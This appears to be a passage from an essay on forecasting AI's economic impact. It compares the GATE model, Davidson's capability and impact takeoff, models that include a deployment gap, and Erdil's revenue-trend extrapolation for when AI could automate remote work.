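Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that in the default simulation of Epoch AI's GATE model, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has taken over only 30% of tasks. For growth above 30%, AI must take over about 50–70% of tasks. Epoch AI's researchers, who introduced the model in *GATE* (2025), write that even on conservative assumptions, the world could build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

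The default dates are much less believable. In the simulation, world output grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. People on the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* also found that figure hard to believe. The planner would also have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output, whereas actual capital spending on AI was still approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

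Potlogea and Ho attribute the huge investment to the size of the potential payoff. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so a planner who knows that AI will eventually do all their work has reason to spend trillions to make this happen sooner. Real investors don't know that it will, and they can't collect all the benefits of their research.

To allow for these problems, Potlogea and Ho cut the apparent return on research to a tenth and gave investors a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. Initial investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above the real figure. They then assumed that nobody who lost a task to AI could move to another. With all three changes, growth was 12% when AI had taken over 40% of tasks and still became explosive around full automation.

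This is good evidence that bottlenecks and cautious investors need not prevent very fast growth once AI actually does most of the work, but weak evidence about when that would happen. The model leaves out adoption and lets software replace manual workers without robots. It also leaves out some things that would raise growth, such as AI inventing better products and production methods.

Training on the scale GATE requires may also be impossible. Even if longer running times and better software both reach their default limits, full automation still takes a training run of about 10^30 raw operations. The technical paper cites research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training between 10^28 and 10^31 operations.

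Epoch AI's guide to the model describes the results as conditional on the settings, and Epoch AI does not treat them as its own forecast. It trusts the general patterns much more than the numbers, and has said that the model still needs calibrating with real-world data.

### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

GATE borrows much of its automation module from an earlier model by Tom Davidson. His *Takeoff speeds report* separates two periods that forecasters often conflate. Capability takeoff is the time AI takes to go from doing some cognitive tasks to doing all of them. Impact takeoff is the time from AI having a significant effect on the world to having a transformative one. Davidson's main measure of capability takeoff is the time AI takes to go from doing 20% of tasks to 100%, each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. One of his measures of impact takeoff is the time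 from 5% economic growth to 20%.

In the hand-run model, capability takeoff, the rise from 20% to 90% in the share of tasks AI can do, takes 2.2 years. Impact takeoff, the same rise in the share of tasks AI actually does, takes 7.4 years, more than three times as long, because the last firms adopt slowly.

Impact takeoff can also be faster than capability takeoff. Suppose AI can do 20% of tasks in 2028 and all of them in 2032. If firms need six years to put the weaker AI to use but only three for the stronger AI, because the stronger AI fits into existing jobs, the effects arrive in 2034 and 2035, one year apart instead of four.

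Davidson's definition of capability already includes some delays. He counts a task as one AI can "readily perform" only if the necessary changes to software and workflow would be profitable and an organisation that prioritised them could make them in less than a year. If using AI for a task would take three years of reorganisation, AI doesn't yet count as capable of that task. A forecaster who takes a capability date from Davidson and adds a full estimate of adoption time would count up to a year of delay twice.

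The model accounts for the supply of chips with a stricter measure, which counts a task as fully automatable only if there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion equally good ones. A system that could do half of all cognitive tasks would fully automate almost none of them if there were only enough chips to run one copy.

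Neither measure includes delays from regulation, unwilling managers or safety concerns. Davidson reports figures for economic impact, but warns that they leave out various possible delays. He thinks impact is probably more important, but also harder to forecast. His model does include physical bottlenecks. In it, even unlimited cognitive work would raise output only about fourfold if machines, buildings and technology stayed the same.

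### Models that include a deployment gap

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* includes an adoption rate, which GATE lacks. It multiplies the share of tasks AI can do by this rate to get the share AI does, and the rate rises along a logistic curve to a ceiling of 80%. If adoption in the hand-run model also stops at 80% of firms, and the curve still passes through the survey figures, AI does half of knowledge work after 3.7 years instead of 3.4. The paper's 60% ceiling on the share of tasks AI can do has a much larger effect, because with both ceilings AI never does half of knowledge work. But that ceiling also covers manual work, and the ceiling for computer work alone could be much higher.

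In this model, adoption can also lead to more adoption. Firms that replace workers reduce total wages, so people buy less, and other firms then replace workers to protect their profits. New jobs can offset this if they appear fast enough. A recession might therefore speed up adoption that had been slow in good years. The paper presents the model as a stress test of the economy, not a forecast, so the adoption curve is an assumption and isn't evidence for any particular speed.

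*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models a different kind of deployment gap, which is the difference in how widely two rival economies use AI. It also models the gaps in their technology and hardware. The leader's better technology leads to wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the technology, and the profits pay for more hardware. In some simulations the follower catches up by copying and investing, but in others a small lead keeps growing, even without AI that improves itself.

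Slow adoption would then delay a country's economic transformation and also hold back its later technology. A government that believed this might remove legal obstacles to AI sooner, which would shorten the delay at home. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that firms can deploy it reliably, so the model can't be used to estimate how long adoption takes.

### Extending revenue trends

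Another method extends a single trend, the money that customers pay for AI, instead of modeling ability, chips and adoption. Ege Erdil (2025) used it in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* to estimate when AI will do all remote work. His median was about 20 years, although the model from GATE, a project he also started, can produce explosive growth within a few years.

Erdil first estimated how much revenue full automation would bring. Wages make up about 60% of American output, and 46% of wages go to jobs that people can do from home, so wages for those jobs total $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the world total would be around $30 trillion. He lowered this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

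Erdil then extrapolated the revenue of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies buy. At a constant percentage growth rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years. But since early 2023, Nvidia's annualized revenue had grown by a roughly constant $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. He chose a path in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. As a precedent, he cited the internet industry, whose revenue rose from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000 and has doubled at most twice since then, after inflation.

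The forecast depends heavily on the growth rate and on whether it falls. OpenAI and Anthropic together had a reported run rate of about $135 billion in the summer of 2026. Starting from there, revenue would reach $20 trillion after:

| Yearly growth rate at the start | Years, if growth stays the same | Years, if each doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 7.2 | 29 |
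| Threefold | 4.5 | 18 |
| Tenfold | 2.2 | 8.6 |

The right-hand column uses Erdil's slowdown of 30% per doubling of revenue, so the starting rate lasts only until the first doubling. Depending on the growth rate and the slowdown, the date ranges from 2028 to the 2050s. If the press reports are right, the two companies' revenue has recently grown at a rate of about sevenfold a year, much faster than the yearly doubling used in Erdil's estimate of seven to eight years. But the two companies may be growing faster than the rest of the industry, and the internet companies also grew very fast until 2000.

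Erdil supports his date with a separate calculation about hardware. He assumes that AI will at first need at least as much computing as a human brain to do the same work, and estimates that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second. By that standard, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 had the computing power of only 4 million people. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, in 20 years they would match about 100 billion people.

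Reaching that total requires computing power to grow only 1.7 times a year. If it kept growing 2.6 times a year, it would reach the total in under 11 years. So this calculation, too, gives a multi-decade date only if growth slows a great deal. Erdil expects that slowdown because he thinks AI will speed up the economy only after taking over much of the work. In GATE, by contrast, investors pay for the chips years before AI earns the money back.

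Like present revenue, a revenue forecast can't separate slow adoption from missing ability, so it gives no length for the deployment gap.

The $20 trillion target is doubtful because it assumes that AI companies will charge as much for remote work as people now earn doing it. Competition could push the price far lower. If AI did all remote work at a tenth of present wages, it would bring in $2 trillion a year, and revenue that doubled every year would reach that level in 3.9 years instead of 7.2.
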